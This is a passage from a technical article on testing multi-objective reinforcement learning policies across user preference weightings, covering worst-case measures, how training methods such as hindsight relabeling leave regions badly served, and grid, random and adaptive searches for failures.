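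Some measures compare the policy with a chosen baseline rather than with the optimum. One example is abandoned preference mass, which *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* defines as the share of weightings where the policy's utility is below 90% of the baseline's.

Readers also need to check whose loss a paper bounds. *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023) defines a set of policies as adequate when, for every weighting, some policy in the set comes within ε of the optimum. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) discusses the ε-indicator, which measures the largest distance between a point on the Pareto front and its closest substitute in the set. That distance limits the maximum loss for a wide class of users but does not measure the average loss.

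Like best-in-set utility, both definitions assume that each user gets the best policy in the set. Under either definition, the faulty policy has a maximum loss of 0, even though a user who sets w = 1 loses 8.

### Dangerous policies can have no utility loss

Utility loss compares what users get with what they asked for, so it does not measure whether what they asked for is dangerous. The optimal policy has no utility loss at any weighting, but it breaks a safety floor of 5 at every weighting below w = 0.25. A search for utility loss would miss the violations in that quarter of the range.

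At w = 0, the policy can give up safety without gaining any speed. Suppose policy Z is exactly as fast as A but has a safety return of −5. Both score 10 when safety has no weight, so Z's utility loss is 0. Lee and colleagues point out that if every weight is positive, a policy with the highest weighted sum cannot improve on one objective without losing on another. If an objective has zero weight, it may be possible to improve it without losing on the others, but doing so does not raise the weighted sum.

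Under standard definitions, such ties are harmless. Hayes and colleagues note that when two policies are equally good for a user, an algorithm can discard either one without reducing the utility available to that user. It could therefore keep Z and discard A.

A small positive safety weight breaks the tie, but only by a small margin. If a policy needlessly gives up d units of safety at safety weight w, it loses w × d in utility. At a weight of 0.05, it could give up 40 units before exceeding a loss limit of 2. In a task where safety returns span ten units, a policy could give up all ten at any safety weight up to 0.2 and stay within that limit.

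The lowest safety return reveals both problems because it is calculated without applying the weights. But it tends to occur at weightings where users asked for little safety. A low return there can mean either that the policy followed the user's preference or that it failed, which is why the lowest return is 0 for both the optimal and the faulty policy.

One remedy is to repeat the search only over weightings that give safety reasonable weight. Above w = 0.25, the lowest safety return is 6 for the optimal policy and 2 for the faulty one. This search shows the fault without a reference policy, but someone has to choose where the restricted range begins. Maximum utility loss doesn't require that choice, so running both searches makes sense.

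### Changing the units moves the worst point

The worst weighting can also depend on how engineers record the rewards. Take the case from the first section in which they record safety in units a tenth the size, so that every safety return grows tenfold. The worst weighting then moves under all three of these measures:

| Measure | Worst weighting, original units | Worst weighting, safety × 10 |
|---|---|---|
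| Lowest scalarized return, optimal policy | w = 4/7 | w = 0.03 |
| Maximum utility loss, always C | w = 0, loss of 6 | w = 1, loss of 10 |
| Lowest safety return, faulty policy | below w = 0.25 | below w = 0.03 |

In the original units, the policy that always follows C seems to fail people who want speed, but in the new units it seems to fail people who want safety, because its shortfall at w = 1 has grown from one unit to ten.

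The lowest safety return changes for a different reason. A is now the best policy only below w = 0.03, so a policy that responds to the new weights follows A less often. A given return vector still meets or misses the floor as before, provided the engineers also multiply the floor by ten. Changing the units of speed would not affect that check either.

Lee and colleagues met the scaling problem in a search that adjusts the distribution of training weightings. An objective with larger reward values dominated the direction of each adjustment, so they replaced each reward with a smoothed version of its rank in the batch. Rescaling each reward by its minimum and maximum worked about as well but requires knowing those limits in advance.

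Another approach is to rescale the loss. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) divides worst-case regret by the largest range of utilities available under the true weights, so multiplying every utility by ten leaves the result unchanged. This makes losses easier to compare across tasks, but it does not determine how much speed a unit of safety is worth, which is what changed in the table above.

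### Averaging the worst tenth

The single worst result in a test is often partly bad luck. Each return is an estimate from a limited number of episodes, and the minimum of many noisy estimates tends to be too low. An average over the worst tenth is steadier. If q is the scalarized return that a tenth of the weightings fall at or below, then

CVaR at 0.1 = E[ w·J(w) | w·J(w) ≤ q ]

Chen, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, used this measure to test ten training methods on two simulated robots, each with one objective for speed and one for saving energy. For each method, they drew 500 weightings uniformly at random, calculated the scalarized return for each weighting and averaged the lowest 50 returns (10%). The table shows five of the methods, along with their averages over all weightings, which the paper reports separately.

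| Method | HalfCheetah, average | HalfCheetah, worst tenth | Walker2d, average | Walker2d, worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORL-FB | 7,690 | 7,124 | 1,870 | 2,304 |
| Q-Pensieve | 6,850 | 6,276 | 1,660 | 1,516 |
| CAPQL | 5,390 | 4,875 | 1,490 | 1,297 |
| GPI-LS | 4,150 | 3,885 | 1,920 | 1,547 |
| PD-MORL | 3,170 | 2,426 | 1,700 | 285 |

MORL-FB, the paper's own method, has the highest tail average on both robots. On Walker2d, PD-MORL ranks third of the ten methods by average but seventh by tail average. Q-Pensieve's average is about 2% lower than PD-MORL's, but its tail average is more than five times as high.

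MORL-FB's tail average on Walker2d is higher than its overall average. That is impossible for a single set of returns, so the two figures must come from different runs or settings. Another table in the paper puts the overall average at 2,230, which is still below the tail average. The contrast between PD-MORL's average and its tail might therefore be partly due to differences between the tests.

Chen and colleagues conclude that MORL-FB avoids catastrophic failures better than the other methods. But a low scalarized return may reflect the task rather than the method, and so may an average of the lowest returns. Comparing two methods' worst results gives firmer evidence. Q-Pensieve averaged 1,516 over its own worst 50 weightings, so it must average at least that over any 50 from the same sample. If both methods faced the same weightings, this includes the 50 where PD-MORL did worst, averaging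 285. PD-MORL's average utility loss over those 50 was then at least 1,516 − 285, or about 1,230.

The four-policy example shows that a tail average can obscure a fault. The milder fault leaves users up to 3 worse off, but it lowers the tail average only from 6.93 to 6.91, because most of the worst tenth still lies around 4/7. The ordinary average shows this fault more clearly, falling from 7.99 to 7.74.

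A tail average can also hide a narrow failure. If an otherwise optimal policy returned (0, 0) at every safety weight above 0.99, its tail average would be 6.23, the same as if everyone in the worst tenth had lost only 0.7.

Random sampling may miss a narrow region. In the five-objective case from the previous section, where 0.01% of weightings put more than 0.9 on safety, a sample of 500 has a 95% chance of containing none of them.

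A verifier could average the largest tenth of utility losses instead of the lowest tenth of returns. This would expose the milder fault, which would score 2.55 where the optimal policy scores 0. It is less effective for the policy that returns nothing when w is above 0.99, because the average loss over that policy's worst tenth is only about 1, while a user at w = 1 loses all 10.

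## How training leaves parts of the weight range badly served

A tester who knows how engineers trained a policy can often guess which weightings it serves badly. The cause may be the choice of training weightings, the reuse of old experience, the handling of conflicting objectives or the rewards themselves. Each tends to affect a different part of the weight range.

### Weightings that training rarely draws

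If engineers draw training weightings uniformly, a network with many objectives rarely trains on weightings that heavily favor one of them. The chance that a given objective's weight exceeds 0.9 is 0.1^(d−1), where d is the number of objectives. Ambadkar and colleagues trained a policy to heat a large building with nine objectives: energy cost, temperature error and sudden changes in power on each of three floors. For nine objectives, the chance is 1 in 100 million per draw. Training lasted 5 million steps, so even with a new uniform draw at every step, the odds would be about 20 to 1 against ever drawing a weight above 0.9 for, say, the first floor's temperature error.

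Weightings that give an objective almost no weight become more common as the number of objectives grows. The chance that the safety weight falls below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95^(d−1), which rises from 5% with two objectives to 19% with five. With many objectives, training therefore covers users who care little about safety much better than those who care almost only about safety.

Engineers can also draw weightings from a Dirichlet distribution, the default for random weightings in the *Weights helpers* of MORL-Baselines, a software library for multi-objective reinforcement learning. How well the draws cover the weight range depends on the distribution's parameters. The table shows three cases in which every objective has the same parameter.

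| Dirichlet parameter | Safety weight above 0.9, two objectives | Above 0.9, five objectives | Below 0.05, five objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (favors lopsided weightings) | 20% | 0.39% | 33% |
| 1 (uniform) | 10% | 0.01% | 19% |
| 5 (favors balanced weightings) | 0.09% | practically never | 0.6% |

The low parameter instead undersamples the middle of the weight range. With two objectives, it puts 13% of safety weights between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 20% under a uniform distribution.

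Some methods leave out the corners by design. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Herman and Yu, 2023) introduced CAPQL, one of the methods compared in the previous section. CAPQL draws its training weightings from a cone around the direction in which all weights are equal. If the edge of the cone is 22.5 degrees from that direction and there are two objectives, the safety weight stays between 0.29 and 0.71. In the four-policy example, B or C is best throughout that range, so A and D are never best during training. If the network kept using B at lower weights and C at higher ones, a user who wanted only speed would lose 2 and a user who wanted only safety would lose 1. The same cone leaves out more of the range as objectives are added. The highest safety weight it allows is 0.53 with three objectives and 0.37 with five.

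A network may generalize well to weightings it has rarely seen, so these figures show where to test rather than where a policy fails. Engineers can easily cover the exact corners in training by adding them to the random draws. MORL-Baselines has a function that returns these weightings, which put 1 on one objective and 0 on the rest. Other methods find badly served weightings during training and steer training toward them.

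### Relabeling old experience

Many training algorithms store each step in a replay buffer and learn from it repeatedly. Each record contains the state, the action, the reward vector, the next state and the agent's weighting at the time. Hindsight relabeling changes that weighting afterwards. The idea comes from tasks with goals, where a robot that aimed for one spot and ended up at another has still produced a good example of how to reach the second spot. Similarly, an algorithm can replace the requested weighting with the trade-off the agent achieved.

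*On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* argues that the analogy with reaching a location fails, because a bad trade-off may be what nobody wanted, while arriving somewhere is a success for anyone who wanted to be there. For example, a one-legged robot that should balance speed against energy use may shuffle forward and fall within a few dozen steps. Relabeling then treats the shuffle as the trade-off the user wanted.

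Suppose an untrained agent in the four-policy task returns E = (1, 2) whatever the weighting. Two-thirds of that return is safety, so relabeling changes every requested weighting to a safety weight of 0.67. The new records are still valid, because the reward vector is unchanged and the algorithm can score it under any weighting. But the network is now trained on only that weighting and learns nothing about the others.

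The study tested relabeling with four training algorithms on nine simulated control tasks, mostly walking, hopping and swimming robots with two or three objectives. Each of the 36 combinations of algorithm and task had about 16 training runs of 150,000 steps, or about 32 for one algorithm on some tasks. Relabeling lowered average utility in 19 combinations, by up to 4.03 standard deviations, and raised it in one, by 1.03. The other 16 showed no clear effect. Relabeling hurt each algorithm on four or five tasks, including a version of CAPQL that drew weightings uniformly, so replacing the cone with uniform sampling does not prevent the problem.

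**Part of the harm reported for relabeling came from a fault in the standard formula for the new weights.** Weights cannot be negative, so the formula sets negative returns to zero before rescaling the rest to sum to one. An energy cost is always negative, so it always gets a weight of zero. On four tasks with such costs, 86% to 100% of the new weightings put all the weight on one objective or weighted every objective equally. The researchers instead rescaled each objective by its minimum and maximum. On a task with a four-legged robot, this changed the effect of relabeling from −1.41 to +0.04. The 19 harmed settings are those still harmed after the correction.

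This fault matters for safety because engineers often record safety as a penalty, with zero for a safe step and a negative number for a collision. The uncorrected formula could then never give safety more weight than the other objectives, and would give it none if any other objective had a positive return.

**Abandoned preference mass measures how much of the range a policy loses.** It is the share of weightings where utility falls below 90% of a baseline's. A policy that always follows C abandons every safety weight below 0.47, or 47% of the range, when compared with the optimal policy. In the harmed settings, relabeling abandoned 69% of the range on average. Across the 32 settings where the researchers could calculate it, abandoned mass had a rank correlation of −0.73 with the effect of relabeling, so settings that lost more of the range tended to lose more utility. The number of distinct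 trade-offs a policy offers had a correlation of only +0.40 with that effect. In the most harmed CAPQL setting, the policy still offered a variety of trade-offs but had become worse at every weighting.

The correlation is partly built in, as the paper acknowledges, because both measures come from the same return vectors. The measure also has two weaknesses for a tester:

- The researchers calculated it from each run's final Pareto front, so it shares the flaw of best-in-set utility: the faulty policy abandons nothing. Using the return at each requested weighting would give 10%.
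- The formula assumes positive utilities. If the baseline scores −100 at some weighting, 90% of that is −90, and a policy that exactly matches the baseline counts as having abandoned the weighting.

**The harm appears suddenly as the share of relabeled experience rises.** The researchers varied this share for CAPQL on the two-objective hopping task:

| Share of experience relabeled | Effect on average utility (standard deviations) |
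|---|---|
| 25% | +0.15 |
| 50% | +0.02 |
| 75% | −0.49 |
| 100% | −3.48 |

A minority of original weightings is enough to keep the network trained across the range. This supports the explanation that the harm comes from lost coverage, because bad labels should do damage roughly in proportion to their number.

Other tests support the same conclusion. Replacing the achieved trade-off with a less noisy estimate recovered only 7% of the loss. Relabeling with random weightings, which keeps the coverage broad, caused no detectable harm in the two tasks where the researchers tried it. In 34 of the 36 settings, the network's prediction errors were smaller under the new weightings than under the original ones. An engineer who watched only the training error would see nothing wrong, because the network predicted well at the few weightings it was trained on.

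In three of the four badly harmed settings examined, utility held up near the achieved trade-offs and fell steeply elsewhere. A tester with access to the replay buffer can therefore plot the weightings used in training and start testing in the gaps.

The proposed repair moves each weighting only a quarter of the way toward the achieved trade-off:

w_used = 0.75 × w_requested + 0.25 × w_achieved

In the 19 harmed settings, this cut abandoned mass from 69% to 6%. It repaired 16 of them by the study's criteria, and the other three had small losses to begin with. Results improved further in the one setting that relabeling had helped, but got worse in one that had previously been unaffected.

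The repair may still leave the agent with too little training at the extreme weightings. While the untrained agent keeps returning E, the mixed safety weights range only from 0.17 to 0.92, and the extremes are used only after the agent starts responding to the weights. The average of 6% doesn't show which weightings remain abandoned, and they could include every safety weight above 0.94.

### A study that found gains

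*Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Shianifar, Schukat and Mason, 2025) reports that adding relabeling to CAPQL raised hypervolume on five of six two-objective robot tasks and average utility on four. On the humanoid robot, average utility rose from 323 to 1,613. The coverage study, by contrast, found no clear effect for CAPQL on its humanoid task and a large loss on the two-objective hopping task, where Shianifar and colleagues found a gain.

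The two studies did not test the same procedure:

| | Coverage study | Shianifar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Relabeled share of training data | 100% in the main comparison | 30% to 70% |
| New weightings | achieved trade-off | achieved trade-off, plus random weightings near the requested one |
| Negative returns | rescaled by minimum and maximum | converted to small positive numbers |
| Filter on new weightings | none in the main comparison | optional check that they fit the achieved return |
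| Training steps | 150,000 | 300,000 |
| Runs per setting | about 16 or 32 | 5 |

The share of records that are relabeled probably matters most. Shianifar and colleagues relabeled 30% to 70%, below the level at which the coverage study found a sharp decline. (The coverage study at one point describes the relabeled records as stored alongside the originals, but its results at 100% make sense only if relabeled records replace nearly all the originals.) The extra weightings also stay close to the requested one. At equal weights, they typically differ from it by 0.07 to 0.15, depending on the setting, so they spread training around each requested weighting without pulling everything toward one point.

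They handle negative returns with the softplus function, log(1 + eˣ), which only partly avoids the clipping fault. Its output is always positive but approaches zero quickly as returns fall. A return of −5 becomes 0.007, so an objective with a large negative return would still get almost no weight.

Shianifar and colleagues warn that careless relabeling can harm learning when objectives conflict strongly. On the simulated cheetah, average utility was almost the same with relabeling (1,603) as without it (1,617), but hypervolume fell by 31%. Ordinary CAPQL had reached further toward one extreme of the front. A tester who looked only at average utility would have missed the drop in hypervolume.

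### Conflicting objectives and collapsed behavior

Ambadkar and colleagues trace poor coverage to two other causes: interference between objectives and a network's tendency to behave the same way at every weighting. Their method, D³PO, modifies the standard algorithm PPO to address both.

To keep training stable, PPO limits how far one round of updates can change an action's probability. An action's advantage measures how much better than expected it turned out, and a positive advantage stops raising the action's probability once that probability is more than about 20% above its old value. Most multi-objective versions of PPO combine the objectives' advantages into one weighted total before applying this limit.

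For example, suppose an action has an advantage of +1 on speed and −0.9 on safety, and both weights are 0.5, so the weighted total is +0.05. If the action's probability has already risen past the limit, PPO makes no further change. D³PO applies the limit to each objective separately, before weighting. The speed term then has no further effect, but the safety term still contributes −0.45 and makes the action less likely.

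Ambadkar and colleagues found that updates for different objectives pointed in opposing directions in 36% to 53% of training steps, and that combining advantages early could cancel 50% to 65% of their total size. Much of this cancellation is disagreement between objectives, which any weighted sum has to settle, though they regard it as lost information. They prove that early combination and D³PO make identical updates as long as the action's probability stays within the limits. In the example, D³PO makes the action less likely even though its total was positive, meaning it was slightly good for this user. When objectives conflict, D³PO tends to pull probabilities back toward their old values, so its benefit may come from steadier training as much as from saved information.

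If cancellation does slow learning, it should do so most where the weighted advantages nearly balance. In the example, 95% of their total size cancels at equal weights, 18% cancels when speed has a weight of 0.9, and none cancels at a corner, because only one objective counts there.

Their tests on the humanoid robot give better evidence for the method than the cancellation figures do:

| Version | Hypervolume (100,000s) | Average utility | Only one return vector on the front? |
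|---|---|---|---|
| Advantages combined early | 1.50 | 287 | yes |
| Advantages rescaled, then combined | 2.67 | 401 | no |
| Full D³PO | 3.76 | 511 | no |
| D³PO without its diversity term | 2.32 | 383 | yes |

On this robot, rescaling accounted for about half the gain over early combination, though the paper calls it a secondary benefit. On the four-legged robot, most of the gain came from applying the limits separately.

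The last row of the table concerns representational collapse, in which a network learns one compromise and follows it whatever the weighting. The damage from complete collapse is worst at a corner, because the gap between the bowl-shaped V(w) and the straight line of a single return vector is always largest there. For instance, a policy that always follows B loses 2 at w = 0 and 4 at w = 1. Running a policy at each corner is therefore a quick test for complete collapse.

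D³PO discourages collapse with a penalty. At each update, it compares the policy's action probabilities at the current weighting w with those at a nearby weighting w′:

penalty = ( KL − α × |w − w′| )²

KL is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and α sets how much the behavior should change for a given change in weighting. The formula penalizes a policy that acts identically at both weightings, except when α = 0. It then rewards identical behavior, and the humanoid policy collapsed to a single return vector. Results were similar for α = 0.1 and α = 1 but worse for α = 10.

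The penalty tests whether behavior changes, not whether it changes correctly. The reversed policy, which gives speed to users who want safety, would incur no larger a penalty than the optimal one. Identical behavior can also be correct. In the four-policy example, B is best at both 0.3 and 0.5, so an optimal policy would count as collapsed under the paper's definition. Lu and colleagues show that this is normal with linear weightings, because almost every weighting leads to one of a few policies at the vertices of the achievable set. CAPQL adds a reward for varied actions to spread the results out. Ambadkar and colleagues expect the ordinary reward to outweigh their penalty when a task has only a few optimal policies, but a tester should still compare returns before treating identical behavior as a fault.

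### When the rewards themselves are learned

In some tasks nobody can write down a reward for each objective, so engineers infer the rewards from human judgments. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi et al., 2026) studies what such judgments can reveal. An expert compares two recordings of an agent's behavior and answers that the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable because each is better on some objective.

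In this model, the chance of a clear preference depends on the sum of the differences across objectives, and the chance of an "incomparable" answer depends on how much those differences vary. The answers therefore determine the sum of the objectives but not the individual ones. Different sets of rewards can produce the same answers, so collecting more comparisons does not help.

A policy trained on the learned rewards consequently acts on a different weighting from the one the user requests:

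w_true = equal weights + c × U(w − equal weights)

Here U swaps or rotates the weighting around the center of the range, and c shrinks its distance from the center. The value of c is the expert's true sensitivity to conflict divided by the sensitivity engineers assume. Drago and colleagues advise assuming a high sensitivity, which keeps c at or below 1.

With two objectives, the learned rewards always lead to policies that are optimal for some true weighting. But if c = 0.4, the true safety weight ranges only from 0.3 to 0.7, however extreme the request. In the four-policy example, A and D again disappear, with the same losses of 2 and 1 as under the cone sampler. The method may also swap the two objectives without anyone knowing. If c = 1 and engineers label them the wrong way round, they get the reversed policy, which still satisfies the guarantee because all of its outcomes are Pareto-optimal.

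With three or more objectives, U can be any of infinitely many rotations and reflections. Near a corner, these can produce negative weights. A half-turn with c = 1, for example, changes a request for (1, 0, 0) into (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3), which rewards the agent for doing worse on the objective the user cares about. Drago and colleagues prove that this cannot happen within a distance of 1/√(d(d−1)) from equal weights. Every policy that is optimal for the learned rewards at such a weighting is also Pareto-optimal for the true ones. The protected region shrinks quickly as objectives are added:

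| Objectives | Share of the weight range inside | Limit on any single weight inside | Guarantee outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | all except the exact corners | 1 | optimal for some true weighting |
| 3 | 60% | 2/3 | approximately Pareto-optimal |
| 5 | 13% | 0.4 | none |

For three objectives, "approximately" means that no other policy improves every objective by more than a stated margin. That margin is largest at the corners of the weight range when c = 1, reaching a quarter of the range of the widest-ranging objective. When c is 0.5 or less, the margin is zero across the whole weight range, but the policy responds to only a narrow band of true weightings.

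These results assume that the expert answers according to the model, that the true rewards are a weighted sum of known features, and that engineers have recovered the answer probabilities exactly from sufficiently varied comparisons. Even inside the protected region, where the policy is Pareto optimal, the theorem guarantees users the best policy for their own weighting only when the weights are exactly equal. At other weights, they may get the policy that is best for different priorities.

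A policy can have zero utility loss on the learned rewards at every weighting and still fail people who want safety. Tests that use those rewards cannot detect this failure, so the tester needs a separate measure of safety, such as the number of collisions, and should check it at the corners of the weight range first.

Asking more specific questions can remove the ambiguity. In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a teacher compares behaviors under a stated weighting, such as 70% safety and 30% speed. The paper proves that this method recovers every trade-off that linear weightings can reach, if the teacher always answers correctly. Drago and colleagues object that the comparisons are demanding for people, who must put numbers on each objective and combine them before answering.

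## Searching the weight range for failures

A tester who cannot analyze a policy's network can still test the policy by running it. A batch of episodes at weighting w gives a noisy estimate of the return vector J(w), and the tester has to decide which weightings to try and how many episodes to run at each. The tester can choose the search target, covered in "Choosing what counts as the worst case", after running the episodes, because one set of return vectors is enough to calculate safety returns, scalarized returns and estimated utility losses.

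A narrow fault, called the hidden fault in the rest of this section, shows how the search methods differ. Suppose a policy for the four-policy task is optimal except when the safety weight is between 0.91 and 0.99, where it follows E = (1, 2). Users with weights in that range lose 7.2 to 7.9 units of utility.

### Grids

A grid divides each weight's range into n equal steps and includes every combination of weights that sums to one. With d objectives, it has (n + d − 1)! / (n! (d − 1)!) points.

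| Objectives | Points, steps of 0.1 | Of these, points where every weight is above zero | Points, steps of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 9 | 21 |
| 3 | 66 | 36 | 231 |
| 5 | 1,001 | 126 | 10,626 |
| 8 | 19,448 | 36 | 888,030 |

At five episodes per weighting, the eight-objective grid with steps of 0.1 takes about 97,000 episodes. Halving the step multiplies that by 46.

Grids with many objectives also cover the range unevenly. With eight objectives, only 36 of the 19,448 points give every objective some weight, so the grid barely tests the weightings of users who care at least a little about everything. The grid does include every corner, where one objective gets all the weight, while random sampling rarely gets close to one. With five objectives, 1,001 uniformly random weightings would include, on average, only 0.1 with a safety weight above 0.9.

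A grid misses any fault that fits between its points. The 11-point grid tests safety weights of 0.9 and 1 but nothing in between, so it misses the hidden fault. Shifting the whole grid by a random amount helps. Ten randomly shifted points spaced 0.1 apart catch a fault of width 0.08 in 80% of cases, compared with 57% for ten independent random draws.

Published tests often use few weightings. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026), which steers language models toward a mix of helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, uses a fixed set of 31. The set includes the three corners, where one objective gets all the weight, because a method that does poorly on the only objective the user asks for has a basic problem responding to requests.

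| Source | Objectives | Weightings | Choice of weightings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 2 | 11 | steps of 0.1 |
| Lee and colleagues | 3 | 13 | corners, edges and interior |
| Kubo and colleagues | 2 | 20 | roughly equal steps |
| *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* | 3 | 31 | fixed set with corners and edges |
| Chen and colleagues | 2 to 5 | 500 | uniformly random |

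These numbers may be enough to compare training methods, but they only weakly support claims about the worst case. On a two-objective task, the worst-served preference that Lee and colleagues report is the worst of 11. The 20 equally spaced weightings would catch the hidden fault, since one falls near 0.947, but a fault half as wide could fall between them.

Grid points can also coincide with the weightings used in training. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues trained three methods on only the corners and the equal weighting, then tested them over the entire range. Two of the three did notably worse than when trained on the full range. A test that reused the training weightings could easily have missed this decline.

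### Random sampling

Testing a random sample of weightings can put an upper limit on the share of the whole range that fails. If a share p of the range fails, the chance that n independent random draws all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 299, this chance is just under 5%. If all 299 draws pass, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that less than 1% of the range fails.

| Largest failing share the tester will accept | Passes needed, 95% confidence | Passes needed, 99% confidence |
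|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

For small p, the number of draws needed for 95% confidence is about 3/p. This number doesn't depend on how many objectives there are, so 299 draws support the same claim for two objectives as for twenty.

Large failures therefore take few random draws to find. In the settings that relabeling harmed, it abandoned an average of 69% of the weight range, and five random draws would miss a region that size only 0.3% of the time. After the repair, 6% of the range remained abandoned, and it takes 49 draws to have a 95% chance of hitting a region that size.

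Small regions take many more draws to find. With five objectives, the corner where safety has more than 0.9 of the weight is only 0.01% of the weight range, and 299 uniform draws would miss it 97% of the time.

The calculation limits the size of the failing region but cannot rule one out. Suppose a policy is optimal everywhere except at exactly w = 0, where it behaves like policy Z, which is as fast as A but has a safety return of −5. Uniform sampling will never find this failure, because a single point takes up none of the range. Users may well find it, because w = 0 is one end of the slider, so the corners and edges of the range need their own tests.

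The result also depends on how the tester draws the weightings. The original faulty policy follows E at every safety weight above 0.9. If the tester draws from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 5, which favors balanced weightings, only 0.09% of draws fall in that range, and the policy passes all 299 tests 77% of the time. With uniform draws, it would practically never pass.

Testing a small region takes far fewer samples if the tester draws them directly from that region. To draw uniformly from the weightings with more than 0.9 on safety, the tester draws a weighting uniformly from the full range, multiplies it by 0.1 and adds 0.9 to its safety entry. With five objectives, if 459 samples from each of the five corner regions all pass, or 2,295 in total, the tester can be at least 95% confident that less than 1% of each region fails. Uniform sampling of the full range would take about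 30,000 passes just to rule out the failure of one entire corner region.

All these numbers depend on two conditions. First, the passes must come from a fresh sample of one fixed policy, so if a test fails and engineers retrain the network, the count restarts from zero. Second, each test must detect a failure when there is one. If the test wrongly passes one failing weighting in five, 299 passes show only that less than 1.25% of the range fails.

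### Letting earlier results guide the search

Grids and random samples ignore what the tester has already learned. Bayesian optimization uses earlier results to choose the next test. It relies on a surrogate model, a cheap statistical model that predicts the result at untested weightings. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted value m(w) and an uncertainty s(w) that grows with distance from the tested weightings. A search for high utility loss runs as follows:

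1. Test the corners, the equal weighting and some random weightings.
2. Fit the surrogate to the estimated losses.
3. Find the weighting with the highest m(w) + 2s(w) and run the policy there.
4. Add the result, refit the surrogate and repeat until the budget runs out.

The formula in step 3 balances following up bad results against exploring unfamiliar areas. For example, a weighting with a predicted loss of 3 and an uncertainty of 0.5 scores 4, while one with a predicted loss of 1 and an uncertainty of 2 scores 5, so the search tests the second one.

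Surrogate-guided search works well when losses rise gradually toward a peak, because each test near the peak shows the direction in which the loss increases. It works poorly on sudden faults. If the first 11 tests are the grid points, the loss is 0 at all of them, because the hidden fault lies between 0.9 and 1. The surrogate may then predict a loss near 0 everywhere, with little uncertainty, and not direct the search to that interval. Preference-conditioned policies often jump from one behavior to another, so a tester should save some tests for random draws that ignore the surrogate. Fitting a separate surrogate to each entry of the return vector also helps, because the tester knows the weights exactly and only needs to predict the returns.

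The tester can also subdivide the simplex. The tester first runs the policy at the corners and at the midpoints of the edges, which takes 6 tests for three objectives, 15 for five and 36 for eight. These points divide the simplex into pieces. The tester then picks a piece whose corners gave poor or very different returns, splits it at the midpoint of its longest edge, tests the new point and repeats.

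On the original faulty policy, this takes eight tests to find where the fault begins, while a grid with the same resolution would need 65. The first two tests, at safety weights of 0 and 1, show that the policy follows E at 1. Tests at 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, 0.9375, 0.906 and 0.891 then place the start of the fault between 0.891 and 0.906.

The same search misses the hidden fault if it stops splitting a piece when the policy behaves the same way at both ends. The policy follows D at 0.875 and at 1, so the search tests nothing between them, although the next midpoint, 0.9375, lies inside the fault. To skip a piece safely, the tester needs a limit on how much the returns can change within it. "Guarantees that cover every weighting" discusses such limits.

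Lee and colleagues run an adaptive search during training. They keep a Dirichlet distribution over weightings, starting from uniform, with one parameter αᵢ per objective. In each round, they draw eight weightings, score the language model's responses and update each parameter:

αᵢ ← αᵢ × exp(−η gᵢ)

Here η is the step size, and gᵢ measures how strongly good scores correlate with a high weight on objective i. If the model scores badly when harmlessness has a high weight, g for harmlessness is negative, so the harmlessness parameter rises and later rounds draw more weightings that favor harmlessness. The model then trains on 64 prompts with weightings drawn from the updated distribution.

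They use a distribution because training on the single worst weighting would improve the model only at that weighting, and the worst weighting can change abruptly as the model changes. Their results also show why it is hard to decide in advance which weightings to focus on. Of three fixed distributions, the one that favored balanced weightings worked best when trading off harmlessness against helpfulness, but worst when trading off humor against helpfulness.

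A tester could run the same update on a finished policy, but the search would be coarse. With two objectives, the distribution has only two parameters, so it cannot concentrate on two separate faults in the middle of the range. Lee and colleagues also limit how concentrated it can become. The update also targets low scores, which need not mean high utility loss.

### A precedent from computer networks

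Hè and colleagues, whose search for high regret covered network conditions instead of weightings, used a second reinforcement learning agent to do the searching:

1. The search agent observes the state of the system and sets the conditions for the next interval, such as the bandwidth of a link.
2. The controller and several standard algorithms run under these conditions in separate copies of the network.
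3. The search agent's reward is the amount by which the best standard algorithm beats the controller.
4. Over many episodes, the agent learns to produce conditions under which the controller does avoidably badly.

Operators first restrict the search to realistic conditions, for example by capping data loss or how fast capacity can change. Without such limits, the agent could exploit situations that never occur in practice.

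The search found larger gaps than four other methods did. For Sage, which sets sending rates, it found an average gap of 64%, compared with 41% for the best of the other methods and 1.7% under normal conditions. For Park, which assigns jobs to servers, the corresponding figures were 43%, 7% and 0.3%.

Plain random sampling came second for both Sage and Pensieve, which chooses video quality. On Pensieve's logarithmic scale, regret search scored 4.84, random sampling 4.00, and normal conditions 1.09. A method that trains a surrogate to predict failures scored only 1.29. Anyone who builds an adaptive search should therefore check that it beats random sampling with the same budget.

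A severe fault can also hide others. Hè and colleagues used the failures to write simple correction rules, then searched again with the rules in place. After three rounds, Sage's average gap fell from 64% to 4%. A tester who repairs one part of the weight range should likewise repeat the whole search, because the next-worst weighting may be elsewhere.

The method carries over to weightings with few changes. The tester replaces the network conditions with w and the standard algorithms with reference policies. The search space is much smaller, so a learned search agent is probably unnecessary. A Pensieve scenario sets the bandwidth for each of 48 pieces of video, while a weighting for five objectives has four free numbers.

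The guarantee on how much the search can miss also carries over, with the same limitation. It depends on the search error ε, and Hè and colleagues say they do not prove that their search agent keeps ε small. A large gap therefore proves that the controller has a serious weakness, but a search that finds only small gaps may have missed larger ones.

### Retesting the worst candidates

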